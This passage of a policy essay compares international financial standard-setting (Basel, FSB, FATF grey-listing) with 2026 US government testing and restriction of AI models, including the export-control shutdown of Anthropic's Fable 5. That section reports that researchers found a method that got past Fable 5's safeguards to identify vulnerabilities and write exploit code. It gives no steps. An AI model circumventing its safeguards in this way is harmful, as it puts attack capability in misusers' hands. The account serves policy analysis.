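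AISI and CAISI have no such buffer. Suppose a law barred the release of any model that succeeds in more than half of its attacks on a simulated network. Kestrel succeeded in four of ten, so it would pass, although its true success rate could be as high as 69%. Testers who thought the model dangerous would be pressed to explain why they disagreed with their own score. If it had succeeded in six, the developer's lawyers would ask about every test setting. In either case, a prudent institute would publish the score without mentioning its doubts.

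A law could instead require the developer to have the test run in a specified way and publish the result, and let a regulator set the threshold. The testers could then give their opinion of Kestrel without changing anyone's legal position. The regulator would need to adopt each new version of the test within weeks, because the abilities of AI agents can double in a few months. The members of the Paris Agreement, who likewise decide whether to adopt new versions of the IPCC's methods, have not made the 2019 refinement mandatory in seven years.

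## Standards that bind through peer review and markets

Advice is binding in practice when no law requires anyone to follow it but the consequences of ignoring it are too serious to accept. The owner of the flats may limit the load on the balconies to satisfy the insurer while still thinking the engineer far too cautious. An owner persuaded by the engineer would drop the limit if new evidence convinced them that the balconies could hold ten people, but one who needs insurance would keep it until the insurer changed its mind.

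International finance has run on this kind of force for decades. A system that works this way needs four parts:

- a standard clear enough for outsiders to tell whether someone has met it
- a comparison of each member with the standard
- publication of the results
- someone who acts on them, such as an insurer, an investor or a foreign regulator

Without the last part, a bad result is only embarrassing.

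### The Basel Committee's grades

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of central banks and bank supervisors from 27 jurisdictions, sets standards for how much capital a bank must have. Capital is money from shareholders and some long-term investors that can absorb losses. Under the committee's *Charter*, its decisions "do not have legal force", but members commit to write the standards into their own law by an agreed date and let the committee review the result. Members decide by consensus, so a standard cannot pass by a narrow vote the way the hormone limits did at Codex.

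The standards are often precise enough to check with simple arithmetic. A large bank may use its own models to estimate how risky its loans are, and a lower estimate means it needs less capital. The final part of Basel III, the committee's response to the 2008 financial crisis, limits this reduction by setting a floor at 72.5% of the capital required under the standard method. For example, if a bank's only business is €100 million of loans to companies, the standard method requires €8 million of capital. If the bank's own model estimates half as much risk, the bank would need €4 million without the floor, but it needs €5.8 million with it. A reviewer would notice at once if a country's law set the floor at 60%, which would require only €4.8 million.

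Reviewers give each member one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and the committee publishes them. In December 2025 Britain received the second-highest grade for its rules on stable funding and on large exposures to single borrowers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). In 2014 the committee gave the EU's capital rules the second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant", according to GlobalCapital's *Regulator Says EU Messed Up Capital Rules*, partly because EU banks did not need capital against certain losses on derivatives trades with many companies, pension funds and governments. The EU kept that exemption when it adopted the final Basel III rules a decade later, so it apparently preferred the low grade to changing the rule.

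An article in the ABA Banking Journal, a magazine of the American Bankers Association, argues that reviewers mark the United States down for technical deviations even though its rules as a whole require more capital than Basel does. The association has an obvious interest in lower requirements, but reviewers can indeed compare the wording of two sets of rules more easily than the safety they provide.

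The committee has had more trouble with deadlines than with content. Members were to apply the last parts of Basel III from 1 January 2023, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. According to the Basel Committee (2025), by the end of September 2025 the revised rules on credit risk were in force in around 80% of member jurisdictions, and those on market risk, the danger of losses from trading, in nearly 40%. The committee also reported that the final standards had taken effect in more than 40% of jurisdictions only during the previous 12 months.

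Peer pressure also slowed adoption, because once a large member delays, the others can delay more easily. In January 2025 Britain postponed its start to January 2027 to wait until American plans were clearer, and the EU twice put off its market risk rules out of concern that its banks would lose business to American competitors.

In March 2026 the central bank governors and supervisors who oversee the Basel Committee said that about 75% of jurisdictions had implemented the outstanding reforms or would do so shortly (MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026)). The committee reports that, with few exceptions, members have now announced that banks must comply by April 2027. A start in April 2027 would be more than four years late, and the committee's timetable for grading the reforms runs to 2030. Still, the standards have led to a lot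 of legislation even though the committee can't legislate. Its members wrote the standards themselves, however, and some would have adopted similar rules anyway.

### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2009, monitors the financial system as a whole. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) is not intended "to create any legal rights or obligations" (Article 23). Members nevertheless commit to implementing international financial standards and undergoing regular peer reviews, in which officials from other members examine what they have done. The FSB describes its method as "moral suasion and peer pressure".

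After Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the FSB reviewed whether governments could quickly provide emergency funding to a failing bank. The review, from October 2026, found that fewer than half had arrangements that were clearly defined, large enough and ready to use at short notice, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding*. If most members have the same gap, few are in a position to criticise the others for it.

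The problem is wider than one review. In October 2025, the FSB's interim assessment of the G20's financial reforms found that members had not fully achieved timely and consistent implementation, despite the monitoring (A&O Shearman's *FSB issues letter and G20 implementation monitoring review interim report*). By March 2026, the FSB (2026) was looking for the causes of a "slowdown". One likely cause is that the FSB has the first three parts of the system but very little of the fourth. A poor review may embarrass a finance minister, but investors rarely sell a country's bonds over its plans for failing banks.

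### How a country gets onto the grey list

Banks worldwide act on the findings of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix their weak controls and a "blacklist" of countries that have made too little progress in fixing theirs.

Listing usually begins with an evaluation. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes a team of about five experts who study a country's controls and spend around ten working days there. The experts grade the country on FATF's 40 recommendations, which mostly concern its laws, and on 11 outcomes, which concern whether the laws work. At least 27 weeks after the visit, FATF's members discuss the report at a plenary meeting and settle the final text.

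According to FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country faces further review if it receives one of the two lowest grades on 20 or more recommendations, or if its effectiveness is low on six or more outcomes. A country can't avoid review by refusing to take part, because FATF also reviews countries that don't participate in its regional bodies or that delay publication of their results.

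A country with poor results normally has a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, FATF agrees an action plan with it and asks for a political commitment to the plan. After one of its plenaries in February, June or October, FATF then announces that it has added the country to its grey list. To get off the list, the country must complete the plan and satisfy inspectors on another visit. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco did so in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Vietnam, which has moved too slowly, has until February 2027 to show tangible improvement.

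FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, two of the three blacklisted countries, but asks for nothing comparable against grey-listed countries. The National Law Review points out that an American bank's duties come from American law, and that grey-listing alone doesn't require the bank to run extra checks on every customer linked to a grey-listed country.

Many banks react anyway. Suppose a large bank in New York earns $200,000 a year from handling dollar payments for a small bank abroad. When the small bank's country goes onto the grey list, the New York bank's compliance department raises the small bank's risk rating, and the extra checks cost $250,000 a year. The New York bank closes the account. It can do so without believing that the small bank launders money, or even reading FATF's report. Lagarda and Verastegui add that many banks build country ratings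 into automated systems and typically update them only when FATF publishes its list, so the official date matters even if everyone expected the listing.

Some of the pressure is legal. The EU usually adds grey-listed countries outside its borders to its own list of high-risk countries, and European banks must then check business with those countries more closely. For these banks, FATF's finding is close to binding by reference, so studies of the effects of a listing measure legal and market pressure together.

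### What a listing costs

The best-known estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by the International Monetary Fund economists Kida and Paetzold. They found that when FATF grey-lists a country, its quarterly capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual output of $40 billion, the loss would be about $760 million a quarter. Foreign companies' direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank lending and other flows fell by roughly similar amounts.

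The list's effect is hard to isolate because investors may pull money out of a country for other reasons, such as a falling currency or rising American interest rates. Economists usually account for such factors with control variables, but Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 candidates, counting variations and combinations. Using all of them would have made the estimate useless, and picking a few by hand would have risked bias.

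Kida and Paetzold used double-selection lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises large coefficients, so variables that add little to the prediction drop out. They ran it once to find the variables that best predicted capital inflows and again to find those that best predicted grey-listing. They then ran an ordinary regression of inflows on grey-listing, controlling for every variable selected in either run. The second run matters because a variable that strongly predicts listing can distort the result even if it predicts inflows only weakly.

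The final sample covered 81 countries from 2000 to 2017, mostly emerging and developing, of which FATF had grey-listed 28. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.6% to 10.5% of GDP. The estimate depends on how long a listing is assumed to matter. The main result covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, and the loss shrinks to 4.8% when the window is one quarter on either side. Listings made up only 0.7% of the observations, but the result changed little when Kida and Paetzold rebalanced the data to give them more weight.

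Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, estimated a much smaller loss of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million a quarter for the same country. They tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from that of the bad news that comes before it. In one test, they looked for a sudden break in inflows at the publication date and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

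Older results vary even more. Among the studies that Kida and Paetzold review, Kudrle (2009) found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens, while Collin and colleagues (2016) found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before.

Kida and Paetzold's figure is best read as the effect of the whole episode, including the months when investors could see a listing coming, and it may also partly reflect the weaknesses that led to the listing. The smaller estimate is closer to the added effect of publication. Either is large enough to concern a finance minister, who also can't count on a quick recovery. Reopening a closed account costs a bank money, and Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows came back after delisting.

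None of this shows that listing reduces money laundering, as Lagarda and Verastegui stress. A government that wants to get off the list may pass the laws that inspectors look for without enforcing them. FATF's 11 outcomes are meant to catch this, but inspectors can check whether a law exists much more easily than whether it is enforced.

### Rules for countries outside the room

U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, counted 39 FATF members. The FATF (2026) describes its wider network as more than 200 jurisdictions and observers. Countries in the network accept evaluation against the standards, but only members set the standards and decide which countries go on the list. Non-members belong to regional bodies that attend the plenary, and can send their own representatives only by invitation. Membership is for "strategically important" countries, in practice large economies and banking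 centres.

Grey-listing falls heavily on countries that had little say in the standards. In February 2025, more than half of grey-listed countries were in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), a Swiss anti-corruption nonprofit. Small banking systems also depend on a few foreign banks for access to dollars, so losing one hurts them more.

Defenders reply that the standards protect everyone, because criminals move money to wherever controls are weakest. The Basel Institute adds that the list has become less lopsided since FATF put Bulgaria, Croatia and Monaco on it in 2023 and 2024. FATF has also changed its criteria to give priority to its own members, other high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets, and it now reviews the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk. FATF (2024) expected this to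 halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list. FATF (2025) reports that Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica have attended plenaries as guests.

These changes affect who gets punished much more than who writes the rules. A guest can explain why a requirement makes no sense in a country where most people use cash, but members still decide. In October 2026 FATF's president said that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had the lowest rating, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Controls in those countries may be that bad, but a standard that nearly every country in a group fails gives little guidance on what to fix first. FATF has now agreed to offer these countries more support.

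The Basel Committee and the FSB both consult non-members through regional or advisory groups and encourage them to adopt standards that members have agreed among themselves.

### Which parts exist for AI

Several writers have proposed copying these bodies for AI. In 2023 Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman suggested a "Geotechnology Stability Board" in *Foreign Affairs*, modelled partly on the FSB. The same year, Robert Trager and colleagues borrowed from FATF in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an international organisation that would certify countries' oversight of AI. Member states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and customs officers would enforce the standards as banks do for FATF. Neither body exists, and today's findings about AI models have only some of the four parts.

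| Part | Basel Committee | FSB | FATF | AI testing institutes, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | Yes, often a number | Yes, in varying detail | 40 recommendations and 11 outcomes | Test methods, but no agreed pass mark |
| Comparison | Every member | Every member | Members and most other countries | Models that developers hand over or that anyone can obtain |
| Publication | Grades for each member | Review reports | Two lists, updated three times a year | Detailed results for a few named models |
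| Someone who acts | Legislators, foreign supervisors, investors | Other members, mostly by criticism | Banks worldwide | Developers who choose to, and some customers |

The lack of a pass mark is a serious gap. Kestrel broke into the simulated network in four of ten attempts, and there is no international standard for how many is too many. A bank can look up a country on FATF's list without knowing anything about money laundering, but a hospital that reads the Kestrel report has to judge the result for itself. China's thresholds for chatbots and the EU's code of practice are more definite, but they get most of their force from the laws behind them.

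Customers are most likely to supply the fourth part, and banks may be the first, because their supervisors ask questions. In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI, and it published the final version in October. They are non-binding, but Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that they will influence supervisors, and advises firms to keep an inventory of their AI systems and manage the risks from outside suppliers more closely. A bank that bought Kestrel after a public warning might then have to explain the purchase to its supervisor. The practices cover how a bank manages AI but don't rate models, so the supervisor would still need a finding from somebody else.

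If customers did begin to act on findings, mistaken findings would cost developers sales. Suppose an institute reports that Kestrel leaks patient records, hospitals switch to a rival, and a month later the institute discovers an error in its test. The institute can quickly correct its report, but the hospitals have already signed new contracts. FATF gives a country months of discussion and usually a year to improve before it publishes a listing. An AI institute with six weeks before a release can't give a developer nearly that long.

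Developers can also escape scrutiny by avoiding evaluation, which countries cannot do under FATF because avoidance invites a review. If a developer withholds a model from Britain's AISI, no one has a result to act on. AISI could change this without a new law by publishing a list of the major models it did not get to test before release, which would have included Claude Mythos 5.1. But the institute depends on developers' goodwill, and a bare list would not distinguish a company that refused from one that the White House had asked to wait.

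## Government model tests and release decisions in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the US government had both the power and the will to act on findings about AI models, a combination that recipients of such findings often lack. Within two weeks it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and got OpenAI to restrict the release of a third. Officials had technical evidence in both cases but published none of it. Their power to act came from export control law, which gives AI testers no formal role.

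### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. A model above a certain threshold would count as a "covered frontier model". The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted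 partners" that would receive it early.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. Kestrel's developer is six weeks from public release, so it could give the agencies the full 30 days and still leave the partners 12 days.

The NSA's director decides which models are covered. NIST, which houses CAISI, is only one of the bodies the agencies must consult when they design the tests and the framework. The order does not mention CAISI, although the centre had been testing unreleased models under its agreements with developers. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reported that some officials were upset that a new group was taking on work CAISI was already doing. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had also told CAISI to stop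 publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order, but its internal testing continued.

A company whose model the NSA designates has no new legal duties. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. An analysis in Just Security, a website on national security law, adds that the order invokes no statute that could support such a requirement, so courts would quickly block any attempt to impose one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer can decline to take part. The NSA's designation is therefore a kind of advice, and Kestrel's developer could release its model immediately after learning that it was covered.

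*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, nevertheless argues that the tests matter more than the disclaimer. A government that wanted mandatory review would need a way to measure when a model becomes dangerous, and the order starts to build one.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, before the framework existed, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands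 of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests.

Researchers at Amazon, rather than CAISI, then made the finding that started the dispute. They found a narrower method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

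At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He described the bypass as serious enough to make a cyberweapon work. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", a remark quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the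 troubling precedent it sets for AI*.

Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions no such request. The company said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of exploit code. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. Its organiser, Alex Stamos, urged the administration to reverse course, according to Tech Policy Press.

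These comparisons make the bypass look much less dangerous than Sacks suggested. But on 12 June the models had been out for three days, and officials could not rule out that the method would expose something worse. That was a good reason to test the method urgently, but whether it also justified cutting off every user depends on what else officials knew, which they have not disclosed.

### The law behind the shutdown

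The letter and its legal basis are still secret. According to Rozenshtein and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's rules cover some kinds of technical information as well as goods. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer there, the rules treat that as an export to France.

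Commerce would normally change such rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. The department has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreigner in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

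The law probably does not reach that far. A model's weights can clearly count as an export, but Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers. A control on the weights alone would have affected the company's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards, but not ordinary customers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to some of that use.

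Commerce could argue instead that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. But Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block those answers, so Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign access would then make sense only if those safeguards were inadequate. The law gave the government the power to act, but its case for doing so depended on whether the safeguards worked, which was in dispute.

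CAISI was well placed to establish that fact, and it is part of the department that sent the letter. But no one in the federal government is legally required to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. The commerce secretary could act on Amazon's report without consulting CAISI, or after consulting it and disagreeing.

### How the controls ended

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming work. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

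CAISI published no results, so the only public account of its tests comes from the company that had the most to gain from a good result. If the account is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the praise also covers the old safeguards. It would be more awkward if CAISI had reached this view before 12 June. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown and that its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer does not report what the tests showed.

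On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline for another five days. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so a decision based only on the strength of safeguards would have restored Fable 5 first. Officials evidently also considered who was using each model.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Reuters saw Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter and quoted part of it in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, published by The Straits Times. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models". The quoted passage does not mention CAISI's tests.

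Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. For models that are a significant advance in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests. It will also provide computing power and report serious bypasses quickly. Repairing one fault in Fable 5 required none of this. After the dispute, the government had much better access to Anthropic's next models than the June order could have guaranteed.

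The dispute was harder to resolve because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. Sacks would presumably have scored it high. A shared scale would not have settled the argument, but they would have known what to measure. One weakness is that the companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would apply to.

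### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its release. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked the company to give the model only to government-approved partners. Axios called this the first such request to an American AI company before a release. Its source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

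OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers".

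OpenAI's published tests do not show why such a tight limit was necessary. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some of the components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It also said that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

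CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios's *Scoop* (2026). Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone two days later. Axios's source described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected to the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

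Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, whose technical abilities he called impressive (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reported that he did not say what the changes were. Altman will soon need the government's goodwill again, so he has a reason to be polite about it. But he had publicly criticised the restrictions only days before, which makes his admission that the product changed more believable.

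It is less clear whether CAISI's findings caused the changes. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's two models list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, or too late for OpenAI to include them in a document about the preview.

### Did a finding decide anything?

Each decision drew its facts from one place and its force from another.

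| Decision | Facts available to officials | Source of the force | Results made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June: bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report; probably some CAISI tests | Export control law | Anthropic's description of Amazon's report |
| 26 June: limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | Previews of the model; OpenAI's own tests | A White House request | OpenAI's own tests |
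| 30 June: lift the controls on Anthropic | The new classifier; CAISI's tests of the safeguards | Export control law | Anthropic's summary |
| 7 July: raise no objection to the full release of GPT-5.6 | CAISI's further tests; talks with OpenAI | None in law | None from CAISI |

Amazon's report is the one most likely to have determined a government decision. The administration had disclaimed mandatory licensing on 2 June and did not stop Fable's launch on 9 June, although government testers had already worked on the model's safeguards. It shut the model down after learning of the bypass, which suggests that the report had some influence. Sacks and Anthropic disagree on most other points, but both say the bypass was the reason for the order.

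Without Amazon's report, the government would probably not have issued the order on 12 June, but officials must have had other reasons as well. If the report alone had been enough, the government would have had the same reason to act against GPT-5.5 and the other models that could do the same things, and Rozenshtein reports that it had no plans to do so. The order also covered Mythos 5, which was deliberately released to trusted partners with fewer safeguards than Fable, so officials could learn little about it from a way round Fable's safeguards.

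Hostility to Anthropic may have been one motive for the export controls. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was fighting the designation in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders, in which CAISI's evaluations had little influence. If that is right, the bypass mostly served to justify what officials already wanted to do.

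A grudge against Anthropic is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the White House restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later over its capabilities and lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks. More plausibly, officials already feared any model as capable as Mythos, and the bypass gave them an occasion to act. Their bad relations with Anthropic may explain why it got an order and OpenAI got a request. The difference may also be due to timing, since OpenAI had shown the government its model and accepted the limit before release, while Anthropic's model was already on the market.

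There is no sign that CAISI's findings contributed to the shutdown, and if its view of the old safeguards was as favourable as Anthropic says, the government acted against the evidence of its own testers. The tests may have mattered more to the two decisions that followed. An official who lets a powerful model back onto the market will want to be able to say that government experts checked it, which could make a good CAISI result necessary in practice. The summer's events can't confirm this, because both models were released after the tests, and only a bad result would have shown whether officials would keep a model off the market because of CAISI's findings.

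The public record so far shows that findings influenced some of the decisions, but that no official had to follow any finding. Anthropic had to obey the Commerce Department's letter, whatever the quality of the evidence behind it. Amazon's report, the letter of 12 June and CAISI's dated results could change these conclusions.

### The unpublished framework

According to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the agencies finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. The administration then told a handful of technology firms that it would not publish the text. People in the industry worried that other firms would stay out because they did not know what they would be joining, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

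CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Without a voluntary disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a review or was never tested. Altman made such a disclosure in September, when he said that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model and called the process "productive".

A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act has revealed little. The nonprofit Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records in September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) called the disclosure only "very partly" successful. In early November the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *The Many Open Questions*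 (Conner, 2026) lists some remaining unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AISI, whose access has reportedly been delayed.

The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities the government fears most. These reasons apply less to the threshold for review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has long published export limits on features such as encryption key length, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An AI developer could likewise know roughly which abilities trigger a review without seeing the test.

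CAISI's silence also seems to have been selective. In July, a month after officials reportedly told it to stop publishing, it released its joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Either the instruction had lapsed or it did not cover Chinese models. The public has more official information about Kimi K3's hacking abilities than about those of the American models the government restricted.

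### Licensing in practice

Critics from both left and right say that the United States now licenses its most capable AI models without admitting it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it argues that the government now sets the standards, chooses the early users and decides when the public gets a model, and that the shutdown of Fable 5 showed other companies what could happen if they refused. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concluded in June that the supposedly voluntary order was creating an involuntary system of preapproval. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor much the same in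 August.

Others objected more to how officials made decisions. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed a failure to hire experts in advance, PYMNTS reports.

The administration replies that the order forbids mandatory licensing and that companies choose whether to take part, which is legally correct. OpenAI broke no rule by releasing GPT-5.6, and would have broken none by releasing it to everyone on 26 June. It had also been cooperating with the White House since before Anthropic lost its models, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its behaviour.

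But a company can be legally free to refuse a request and still find refusal too expensive. Suppose the White House asks Kestrel's developer to limit the model to 20 customers for two weeks, which would cost $20 million in sales. A shutdown like Anthropic's would cost it $200 million. If the developer cares only about money, it should agree if it thinks refusing carries more than a 10% chance of a shutdown. Few developers would have put the chance that high before 12 June, but many would afterwards. The request to OpenAI needed no legal force of its own, because the letter to Anthropic had shown what the government could do.

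The arrangement is harsher than a licence in one respect. An applicant for a licence usually knows the criteria, receives a decision with reasons and can appeal. OpenAI had no published criteria to meet and no official decision to challenge. The critics' description fits June and July well. The months since August are harder to judge, because the secrecy the critics complain about also hides whether the government has made further demands.

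CAISI's role is ambiguous. It can't order a shutdown, but a developer that fears one has strong reason to take its findings seriously. The developer is responding to what officials might do, though, and would have to respond the same way to a report from Amazon or any other company the president listened to.

### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which moves much of the checking back to the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator then checks it again. An independent committee of the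 company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. His administration had restricted two companies' models three months earlier, and the accord does not rule out further restrictions.

The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls work as intended. It could truthfully report that Kestrel's monitoring system was in good order without saying whether Kestrel was safe to release. The accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two auditors could therefore approve controls of very different strength.

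The companies have since accepted some dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that by 31 December the companies would form their internal teams, hire their external auditors and announce a process for setting up the controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and that each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against.

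An auditor's finding goes to the board committee, whose members must ensure that the company addresses it. The published terms set no deadline for this and do not require the company to delay a release in the meantime. According to Crowell & Moring, a separate government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February, 120 days after Trump announced it. The task force could ask for the auditors' findings, but the signatories have not promised to share them.

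## Should a technical finding be able to stop a model?

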